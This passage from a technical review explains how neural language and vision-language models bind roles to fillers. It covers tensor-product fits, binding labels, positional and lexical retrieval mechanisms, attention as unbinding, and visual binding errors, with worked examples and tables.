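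### Moving "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer

McCoy and colleagues also edited single role-filler pairs, much as in the proposed test that replaces Jack with Bill. Take the sentence "the clever doctor helped the lawyer". To make GPT-OSS treat the lawyer as the clever one, they change its vectors as follows:

new vector = old vector − W(f ⊗ r₁) + W(f ⊗ r₂)

where f stands for "clever", r₁ for the adjective of the subject and r₂ for the adjective of the object. They edit every token whose vector should contain "clever", at every layer, with role vectors that match the token. GPT-OSS then responds as if its input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

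| Task | Edit | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | change one number | 97.8% |
| Arithmetic | swap two numbers | 97.8% |
| Python | change a letter in a list | 99% |
| Python | move a letter to another list | 95.0% |
| Python | change which function the program calls | 95% |
| Present tense | move an adjective from object to subject | 98.0% |
| Present tense | move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 89.2% |
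| Present tense | move a relative clause from object to subject | 95.8% |

In one arithmetic example, changing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 to an 8 should change the answer from −14 to −34. The average success rate across 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%. Most of the table's examples are above that average, so some of the other edits worked less well.

These edits might change only a word's position, not its grammatical role. To check this, the researchers paired edits that move an adjective between the same two positions. In one sentence, moving "popular" from fifth to eighth place takes it from a phrase about the subject to the object. In another, the same move takes it from the object to a phrase about the object. If only word order mattered, either edit would work on either sentence. Edits succeeded at least 94% of the time on the sentence they were meant for. On the other sentence, they succeeded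 at most 7% of the time in 12 of 16 comparisons. In the remaining four, all with relative clauses, they succeeded between 38% and 61% of the time, so word order probably has some influence there.

Editing only the word's own token worked almost as well for replacing the word, but much less well for changing its role. GPT-OSS therefore seems to store a word's identity mostly at its own token and its role across many tokens.

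McCoy and colleagues take the edits' imperfect success rate as evidence that neural networks are only approximately symbolic. By Guarini's strict definition, GPT-OSS would then not implement a symbol system. But some edits may have failed because the researchers chose the wrong roles or fitted the vectors imprecisely, and those failures would not be evidence about GPT-OSS.

### Pairs left out of the fit

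The formula can fit familiar pairs well even if the code is conjunctive. If the filler and role vectors are long enough, every pair can have its own cell in the table, and W can assign an unrelated vector to each cell. The formula would then be a lookup table with separate entries for "dogs as subject" and "dogs as object".

A tensor-product formula can closely fit a network's encodings even when the network has no systematic binding. McCoy and colleagues showed this with a network they built, whose encoder gave every letter-position pair its own random vector. The formula worked well on the pairs used to fit it but failed completely on pairs left out. For a second network, whose encoder was itself a tensor product, the formula also worked on the left-out pairs.

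They then left some letter-position pairs out when fitting the formula to the trained networks. If the formula never received an example with C in third place, it would have to predict the vector for that pair from its separate vectors for C and for third place. Even without systematic binding, the formula could place all the familiar pairs correctly and guess the order of the remaining n letters. That guess would be right with probability 1/n!, or about 4% with four missing pairs.

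The formula did clearly better than the once-in-n! rate for almost all the networks, including all seven language models. The exceptions were GPT-OSS on arithmetic and a small Transformer that interleaved letters. Success often required an extra penalty for using more dimensions than the formula needed. In preliminary tests on full-stop vectors from three language models, accuracy on examples with five missing pairs was 0% without the penalty and between 86% and 90% with it, compared with a once-in-n! rate of 0.8%.

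This is good evidence against a purely conjunctive code, but it doesn't show that the language models can handle new combinations, because the researchers left the pairs out only when fitting the formula. GPT-OSS had already learned from text in which ordinary nouns occur as both subjects and objects. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network might develop systematic vectors only for combinations in its training data. That would explain how a network could have reusable parts and still fail on "hedgehog" as an object.

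### What the matrix can hide

The formula contains a tensor product, but a good fit does not mean that the network uses one. Circular convolution adds up cells of the tensor product table, and a matrix can do this too. The earlier role (0.8, 0.6, 0) and filler (5, 2, 7) gave a table with these nine cells, listed row by row:

(4.0, 1.6, 5.6, 3.0, 1.2, 4.2, 0, 0, 0)

If the first row of W is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0), it adds 4.0, 4.2 and 0 to get 8.2, the first element of the circular convolution. Two more rows of ones and zeros give the other elements, 4.6 and 6.8. A different W keeps only the first, fifth and ninth cells, which gives the element-wise product. Since W acts on the sum of all the tables, the same W works for any number of pairs.

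A network that used holographic reduced representations or Multiply-Add-Permute would therefore fit the formula perfectly. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that all major VSAs are special cases of their formula, and that a good fit cannot show which one a network uses. They claim only that networks combine roles with fillers by some form of multiplication and add up the results, not that networks calculate tensor products to produce their vectors.

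W compresses the table from 400 cells to a 64-element encoder vector in the letter networks, and from 5,000 cells to 2,880 elements in GPT-OSS. In this respect, the fitted code resembles a fixed-length VSA more than an uncompressed tensor product.

When a vector holds only one role-filler pair, W can fit it even if the network only adds the role and the filler. Suppose each has an extra element that is always 1. Their table of products then contains an unchanged copy of the filler in one row and of the role in one column, and W can add the two. A good fit to a single pair therefore does not show that the network multiplies the role and the filler. With several pairs, a sum would not preserve which filler goes with which role, so the full-stop vectors must contain more than a sum of separate words and roles.

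Nested structures might help narrow down which binding operation language models use, because commutative binding cannot distinguish the agent of an object from the object of an agent. The tests on GPT-OSS included relative clauses, but the researchers gave each position in a clause its own role instead of building that role from simpler ones, so they have not tested whether language models bind recursively.

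### Labels that mark a pair

Binding by addition can work when the items stay in separate vectors. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found an early example in the LLaMA and Pythia language models. They gave a model a text in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked it for Bob's city. Their evidence suggests that the model gives each person-country pair two matching label vectors, and adds one to the person's vector and the other to the country's. "Alice" gets the first label in a set for people, and "France" gets the first in a set for countries. "Bob" and "Thailand" get the second label in each set. To answer, the model selects the country whose label matches Bob's.

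| Token | Contents of its vector |
|---|---|
| Alice | Alice + first person label |
| France | France + first country label |
| Bob | Bob + second person label |
| Thailand | Thailand + second country label |

The tokens keep separate vectors, which preserves the pairings. Adding all four vectors together would lose them, because the total would be the same whichever country had the first label.

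Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two country labels by averaging over many texts. They then added this difference to the first country's vector and subtracted it from the second's, which should swap the labels. LLaMA 30B matched people to their original countries 99% to 100% of the time before the change and at most 3% of the time afterwards. Swapping the labels on the people had the same effect, and swapping both sets restored the original answers. Adding and subtracting random vectors instead had almost no effect.

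The label does not depend on the token's exact place in the text. When Feng and Steinhardt altered the position information so that the two people appeared to change places, the answers stayed nearly the same. They found such labels in every sufficiently large model of both families, and labels from one task also worked in others. But in one question-answering task, the model used a different method. Their main experiments involved only two pairs, so they did not show how well the labels would work in longer texts.

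### Three ways to find the answer

Models need more than one method to bind items in longer texts. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied texts with up to 20 groups of related items. They tested nine models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They ran all nine on two of the ten tasks, and two of the models on all ten.

The researchers found three mechanisms:

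- The *positional* mechanism records which group contains the answer, such as the second one.
- The *lexical* mechanism uses the item named in the question to find its partner.
- The *reflexive* mechanism uses a pointer that leads directly to the answer.

To separate them, the researchers ran a model on two texts. In this example, the first text ends with a question about what Tim loves, and the second with a question about what Ann loves. The researchers then copied the vector at the last token of the second run into the first run, just before the layer where the model looks up the answer.

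| Group | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |

Without the copied vector, the model outputs "tea". With it, the positional mechanism leads to "jam", because Ann was in the second group of the second text. The lexical mechanism leads to "ale", Ann's partner in the first text, and the reflexive mechanism leads to "pie", the answer in the second text.

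With 20 groups, the models' answers almost always followed the positional mechanism for the first and last groups, but only about 20% did for groups in the middle. Many of the answers that none of the mechanisms predicted came from groups near the correct position. This resembles unbinding with overlapping role vectors, which returns part of the neighbouring roles' fillers. In tests, the models' vectors for middle groups were hard to tell apart by position, which supports the comparison.

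The answer's position in its group determines which of the other two mechanisms helps more. These models read from left to right, so a token's vector can contain information only about that token and earlier ones. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "tea" can contain information about Tim, which lets the lexical mechanism answer "What does Tim love?". That mechanism can't answer "Who loves tea?" because the vector at "Tim" can't contain information about tea. Instead, the vector at "tea" holds a pointer to "Tim", which the model retrieves when it processes the question and then follows back to "Tim".

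The copied vector might have contained the answer itself instead of a pointer to it. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", a word not in the first text. After the copy, the model did not answer "cod", as expected if the vector held a pointer with nothing to point to. When they copied the vector from one layer later, after the lookup, the model answered "cod".

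They then combined the three mechanisms in a simple model that predicts how strongly a language model favours each group:

score of group i = position term + lexical term + reflexive term

The position term is a bell curve centred on the expected group and wider in the middle of the list. The other two terms each raise the score of a single group. With all three terms, the similarity between the predicted and actual probabilities for Gemma 2 2B on one task was 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. Always predicting the group at the expected position scored 0.44, while treating all groups as equally likely scored 0.50. In these runs, the copied vector made the mechanisms point to different groups. When the researchers made the positional mechanism point to the same group as one of the others, the language model consistently chose the expected answer.

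Adding unrelated sentences between the groups weakened the lexical mechanism. With about 10,000 tokens of them, the positional mechanism also became very imprecise for groups in the first half, except the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this may be why language models sometimes overlook information in the middle of a long text. The nine models date from 2024, so current models may combine the mechanisms differently.

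### Is attention an unbinding operation?

All three mechanisms depend on attention. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Attention as Binding*, proposes that attention is itself an approximate form of vector-symbolic binding and unbinding. In attention, every token j has a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ, and the token that needs information has a query q. The result is

o = Σⱼ αⱼ vⱼ, where αⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σₗ exp(q · kₗ / √d)

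and d is the length of the keys. The weights αⱼ are positive and add up to 1, and the largest goes to the key most similar to the query. Dhayalkar treats keys as roles, values as fillers and the query as the role used for unbinding. The running total to which each layer adds its output plays the part of bundling.

The equation is the standard definition of attention, but matching its parts to roles and fillers is an analogy. Without the exponential and the division, the match would be exact, because

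Σⱼ (q · kⱼ) vⱼ = (Σⱼ vⱼ ⊗ kⱼ) q

The right-hand side is Smolensky's procedure of adding up tensor products and unbinding with q. Ordinary attention differs by making the largest weight much larger than the rest. Suppose there are 20 keys and, after division by √d, the right one scores 6 points more than each of the others. Its weight is then e⁶ / (e⁶ + 19), or about 95%, so the other 19 values together get only 5% of the weight. This makes attention resemble unbinding followed by a partial clean-up.

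The analogy between attention and VSAs is weaker for binding. A VSA combines a role and a filler into a new vector, whereas attention keeps keys and values as separate vectors, and a key is paired with a value only because both come from the same token. The weights αⱼ determine which values the model retrieves but do not create the pairs.

Dhayalkar expects the analogy to hold best when keys are nearly orthogonal, attention focuses on a few tokens, and the model's vectors stay at consistent scales. The paper leaves open whether these conditions are enough for an exact match. Dhayalkar also attributes errors such as confusing two variables to failures of binding, and proposes measuring how easily fillers can be recovered and how much stored pairs interfere. The paper contains no experiments, so there is not yet direct evidence for its explanation of errors or its proposed measurements.

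### Many vectors or one

A Transformer adds a vector for each new token and leaves the existing ones in place, whereas a VSA adds every new pair to the same vector. The Transformer doesn't need to compress the text into one vector, but its memory grows with the text. A VSA needs about 43,000 numbers to hold 1,000 pairs from a vocabulary of 1,000 items with a 1% error rate, according to the formula of Frady and colleagues. If each pair takes two tokens, a model with GPT-OSS's vector length of 2,880 produces 5.76 million numbers at every layer for the same 1,000 pairs, though they also represent much more than the pairs.

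Even when every item has its own vector, attention still has to distinguish the pairs to find the right token. The position signal that Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied becomes unreliable despite these separate vectors, and a longer memory cannot fix this if the vectors for neighbouring positions are too similar.

Transformers can also learn to pack many pairs into one vector when they have to. In the letter tasks, McCoy and colleagues compared an ordinary Transformer with one whose decoder could read only the vector at the first letter. One role-filler pair per vector was enough to fit the ordinary Transformer. In the restricted Transformer, the first vector had to hold the entire list, and a sum of role-filler pairs fitted it with an average accuracy of at least 97.3% in each of the three tasks. GPT-OSS appears to combine the two methods, since it has a vector for every token and each vector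 also holds information about earlier tokens and their roles.

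## Binding errors in vision models

A vision-language model takes images as well as text. It typically divides an image into small patches and gives each patch its own vector, so it does not have to add a whole scene into one vector. Yet in 2024, the leading models still sometimes attached one object's colour to another object's shape, a mistake that resembles the "ghost" objects of the superposition catastrophe.

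### Errors that follow shared features

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, tested GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 on four tasks. The description task was to list the colour and shape of every object in a picture of 8 to 15 objects. The researchers estimated the risk of confusion by counting feature triplets, which are sets of three objects where one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different one. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that loses track of the pairings may report a yellow X. Errors rose with both the number of triplets and the number of objects. But they varied the number of triplets by changing how many colours and shapes they used, so scenes with many triplets also contained objects that were more alike overall.

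In the search task, each model had to decide whether a target was present among 4 to 50 other objects. All four models were always right when the target was the only green shape among red ones. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so that neither colour nor shape alone could identify it, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell steeply as the number of objects grew. People show the same pattern when they have to answer quickly. *I Spy With My Model's Eye* (2025) also found that GPT-4o got worse at such searches when the display held more objects, though Claude Sonnet showed a much smaller gap between one of the harder searches and the easy one.

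The models counted up to about five objects well but did much worse with six or more. They did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to interference between similar objects. But counting identical red squares requires keeping the squares apart, not pairing colours with shapes, so it is closer to what Greff and colleagues call segregation.

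The analogy task showed a pair of objects and asked which of two other pairs had the same relations, such as "same shape, different colour". Showing each pair in a separate image, instead of one combined image, raised GPT-4V's accuracy on the task from 91% to 99%, and its accuracy at listing all the features from 85% to 100%. This suggests that some apparent failures of reasoning were really failures to keep objects apart. However, Gemini Ultra 1.5 chose the right pair only 56% of the time, barely better than guessing, even though it listed all the features correctly in the combined image.

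### How newer models do

The leading models of 2026 now rarely fail at simple conjunction searches. In *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, Wick (2026) asked models whether a red T was present among red Ls and black Ts. With 32 letters, GPT-4o was right 50% of the time and o4-mini 54%, which is no better than chance. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were both right 98% of the time. They also counted one to four Ts among Ls with 96.7% and 99.3% accuracy, respectively.

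Smaller models without step-by-step reasoning did much worse. In *Human-Like Attention?*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) gave the same displays of up to 256 objects to 1,250 people and three lightweight models from 2025. When the target shared its colour with some objects and its shape with others, the models' error rates reached 40% to 50% in the harder large displays. Conditions that were hard for people were mostly hard for the models too (their error rates had a correlation of 0.82). But the models also missed about half the targets in the largest displays when the target differed only in surface texture. That search depends on a single feature, so trouble perceiving individual features must explain some of the errors that look like binding failures.

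The newest models still make visual mistakes, but many of them have little to do with pairing features. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, chosen because earlier models had got them or similar ones wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% correctly on a single try. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers came from visual perception errors. The most common causes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting (23%).

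*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) used harder visual tasks, such as counting the connected pieces of a drawing. People scored 96.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 10.6%. Pairing colours with the wrong shapes is unlikely to be the main reason for GPT-5.5's low score, since it found nearly every red T in Wick's displays. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.5.

### What interference says about the code

Campbell and colleagues conclude from the binding errors reported in 2024 that the models represent objects with shared, reusable features. If a model used a conjunctive code, with a separate representation for every combination of features, its representations of a green triangle and a yellow one would have nothing in common and would not interfere. The researchers also predict that extra training on crowded scenes could remove the errors only by making the code more conjunctive, which would harm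 generalisation.

The argument rules out a strictly conjunctive code but not an intermediate one, in which each combination has its own pattern but the patterns overlap. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open-weight model, images of single objects in four colours and four shapes, and measured how similar its vectors for the 16 combinations were. Objects that share one feature should have intermediate similarity under a compositional code, but be no more similar than any other two objects under a conjunctive code. The measured similarities correlated at 0.93 with the compositional pattern and 0.63 with the conjunctive one.

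The second figure is weaker evidence for conjunctive codes than it seems. Suppose the compositional pattern assigns 1 to identical combinations, 0.5 to combinations that share one feature and 0 to the rest. Its correlation with the conjunctive pattern over all 256 cells is also 0.63, because both patterns have their highest values where a combination is compared with itself.

This test separates the two VSA encodings that Hersche and colleagues tried. Products such as red ∘ square look conjunctive, while sums of role-filler pairs look compositional. But the plain sum red + square, which involves no binding, also looks compositional. With only one object in each image, the test cannot distinguish the two kinds of sum.

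### Measuring binding information

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, propose a direct measure of how much a representation records about pairings. Let Z be the representation of an image, F the list of features present and O the list of objects present, where an object is a combination of features. Binding information is the mutual information between O and Z, which is the amount by which knowing Z reduces uncertainty about O:

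I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

H(O) is the uncertainty about the objects before seeing Z, and H(O | Z) is what remains afterwards, both in bits. Feature information, I(F; Z), is the same quantity for the list of features. Since the objects determine the features, some binding information is really information about features. Subtracting it leaves the part that concerns only the pairings:

I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z)

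Suppose every scene contains a square and a circle, one red and the other either blue or green, and that the four possible scenes are equally likely. Identifying the scene takes two bits, one for whether the second color is blue or green and one for which shape is red.

| Representation | Feature information | Binding information | Beyond features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the four feature vectors | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
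| Sum of the two bound pairs | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 bit |

Nobody can compute H(O | Z) directly for a large network, so Huang and colleagues estimate it by training a probe, a separate model that predicts from Z which objects are present. The probe's average prediction loss is at least H(O | Z), so a weak probe underestimates the binding information.

DINOv2-Large is an image network that produces a vector for each patch and one summary vector for the whole image. Each test image contained 18 objects, drawn from the 64 combinations of eight colours and eight shapes. The features accounted for only 7.0 of the 39.9 bits of uncertainty about the objects. The table gives the share of the available information that each probe recovered.

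| Vectors and probe | Binding information | Beyond features |
|---|---|---|
| Summary vector, linear | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Summary vector, quadratic | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Summary vector, deep network | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| All patch vectors, attention and quadratic | 92.2% | 94.1% |

The summary vector therefore holds less than half of the binding information that the deep network could have extracted, while the patch vectors hold nearly all of it. Huang and colleagues also prove that later processing cannot add binding information to a representation, so a system that receives only the summary vector cannot recover the missing pairings.

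In a version with seven colours and seven shapes, increasing the input resolution of CLIP, another image network, from 224 to 336 pixels also raised its score for binding beyond features from 47.7% to 56.4%.

### Why a product recovers the pairings

A linear probe multiplies each element of a vector by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A quadratic probe can also multiply elements by each other. To see why this matters, suppose a vector records where each feature occurs. For a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, its eight elements are:

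| Feature | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | 0 |
| blue | 0 | 1 |
| square | 1 | 0 |
| circle | 0 | 1 |

The dot product of the "red" and "square" rows is 1 because both features are on the left. The dot product of the "red" and "circle" rows is 0. These products correctly identify the red square.

A linear probe cannot distinguish scenes with a red square and a blue circle from scenes with a blue square and a red circle. If the red square and blue circle trade places, every 0 in the table becomes a 1 and every 1 becomes a 0, so the vectors for the two arrangements add up to 1 in every cell. The vectors for the two arrangements of a blue square and a red circle also add up to 1 in every cell. Any set of fixed weights therefore gives both pairs of scenes the same average score, so no threshold can separate one pair from the other.

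The table is a sum of tensor products, with features as fillers and positions as roles. Unbinding it with "red" gives the positions of red things, unbinding it with "square" gives the positions of squares, and the dot product of the two results measures how much they overlap. A VSA that binds features to positions, or to Gayler's object labels, would give the same result with some noise. Huang and colleagues found that a probe of this form worked fairly well on DINOv2's summary vector. It used one set of weights for each colour and one for each shape, and took the dot product of the two results. Its loss was 24.4 bits, compared with 22.0 for a quadratic probe with six times as many parameters.

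If DINOv2-Large bound colours directly to shapes and summed the products, a linear probe could detect a product such as red ∘ square with a single dot product. The model's vectors have 1,024 elements, ample for 18 pairs, so the probe should recover nearly all the information beyond features. It recovered only 0.8%, so the summary vector probably does not contain a simple sum of colour-shape products.

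The success of quadratic probes suggests multiplicative binding but does not prove it, because the probe performs the multiplication and DINOv2 may not perform any itself. A network that had learned a separate unit for "red on the left" would produce the same results as in the table above. The probes also do not show that a model uses the information they detect, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

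### Positions as labels

In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) studied how one model, Qwen2-VL-7B, finds an object's features among the patch vectors. The model received a picture of several objects and a caption that described all but one, and had to describe the remaining one. In the middle layers, the vector at the end of the caption mainly represented that object's position, and in later layers it represented the object's colour and shape. The model apparently identifies the object's position first and then uses it to retrieve the object's features.

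To test this, the researchers asked the model for the colour of a given shape and altered the keys, the vectors that attention uses to select patches. They averaged the difference between the keys at two positions over many images, then added this average to the keys of one object and subtracted it from the keys of the other. When they did this in the layers that retrieve features, the model gave the other object's colour 93% to 99% of the time.

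The averaged difference worked whatever colours and shapes were present, so it acts like a symbol for a place, regardless of its contents. It resembles the labels that Feng and Steinhardt found in language models. In VSA terms, the position serves as a role and the features as fillers. However, each object keeps its own patch vectors, and the model selects among them by attention, without reversing a binding.

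These position labels were weaker when objects shared colours and shapes. The researchers averaged the vectors for each target position across scenes with distinct objects, then inserted that average at the end of the caption in scenes with shared features. This recovered about half of the lost accuracy.

| Grid | Distinct objects | Shared features | Shared features, position replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
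| 3 × 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 × 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The inserted vector gives the model part of the answer, the missing object's location, but not its colour and shape, so the model must still have retrieved those from the image. In these cases the information was present, but the model had retrieved from the wrong place. A VSA could fail in the same way if it unbinds with the wrong role, even when unbinding is exact.

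### One object at a time

People avoid binding errors by attending to objects one after another. Haputhanthri and colleagues studied a similar procedure in models that "point", or write down each object's coordinates before answering. In Molmo-7B, which was trained to point, internal attention moved from object to object along with the written coordinates. Replacing the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another changed the coordinates the model wrote. When the new pattern came from an object later in the sequence, the model continued from there and skipped the objects in between. When it came from an earlier object, the model did not start again from that object, so it seems to keep track of how far it has got.

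The researchers then trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The direct version answered straight away, while the pointing version first listed each object's coordinates, shape and colour. For the search task, they trained both on 2,000 scenes of 50 objects with at most one target each. Both versions were almost perfect on tests with one target, but only the pointing version still did well when there were more targets. More targets should make the search easier, so the direct version had probably learned a shortcut. For the counting task, they trained both versions on scenes with up to ten objects and tested them on scenes with 11 to 15. The direct version's accuracy fell to 0% on larger counts, while the pointing version still did well.

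These results are weaker evidence about new combinations than they first appear. The targets in the search tests were ten colour-shape pairs that had never been targets in training, but published examples of the training answers list at least two of them, a grey T and a blue F, as distractors. The direct version also did well with a single target, so the new pairs apparently did not cause its failures. In the counting task, the direct version had never produced a number above ten during this training, whereas the pointing version gives each object a number in turn and can copy the last one.

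Accuracy was lower when the model wrote dots instead of coordinates, or described each object before giving its coordinates, so the benefit does not come only from writing a longer answer. Pointing also drew the model's attention away from distractors that shared a feature with the target. Extra reasoning in words helps less reliably. Kelly and colleagues scored models on whether they answered four related questions correctly on every attempt. More reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones.

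Attending to objects one at a time works because a plain sum of features is unambiguous when it describes a single object, and the written list keeps each object's features separate from the next one's. Neither step requires a reversible binding operation. The list grows with the number of objects, but a long list is not always necessary. In Wick's searches, GPT-5.5 wrote about five more tokens of reasoning for each added letter when the target was present, while Claude Opus 4.8 typically wrote about five tokens in total and was just as accurate with 32 letters.
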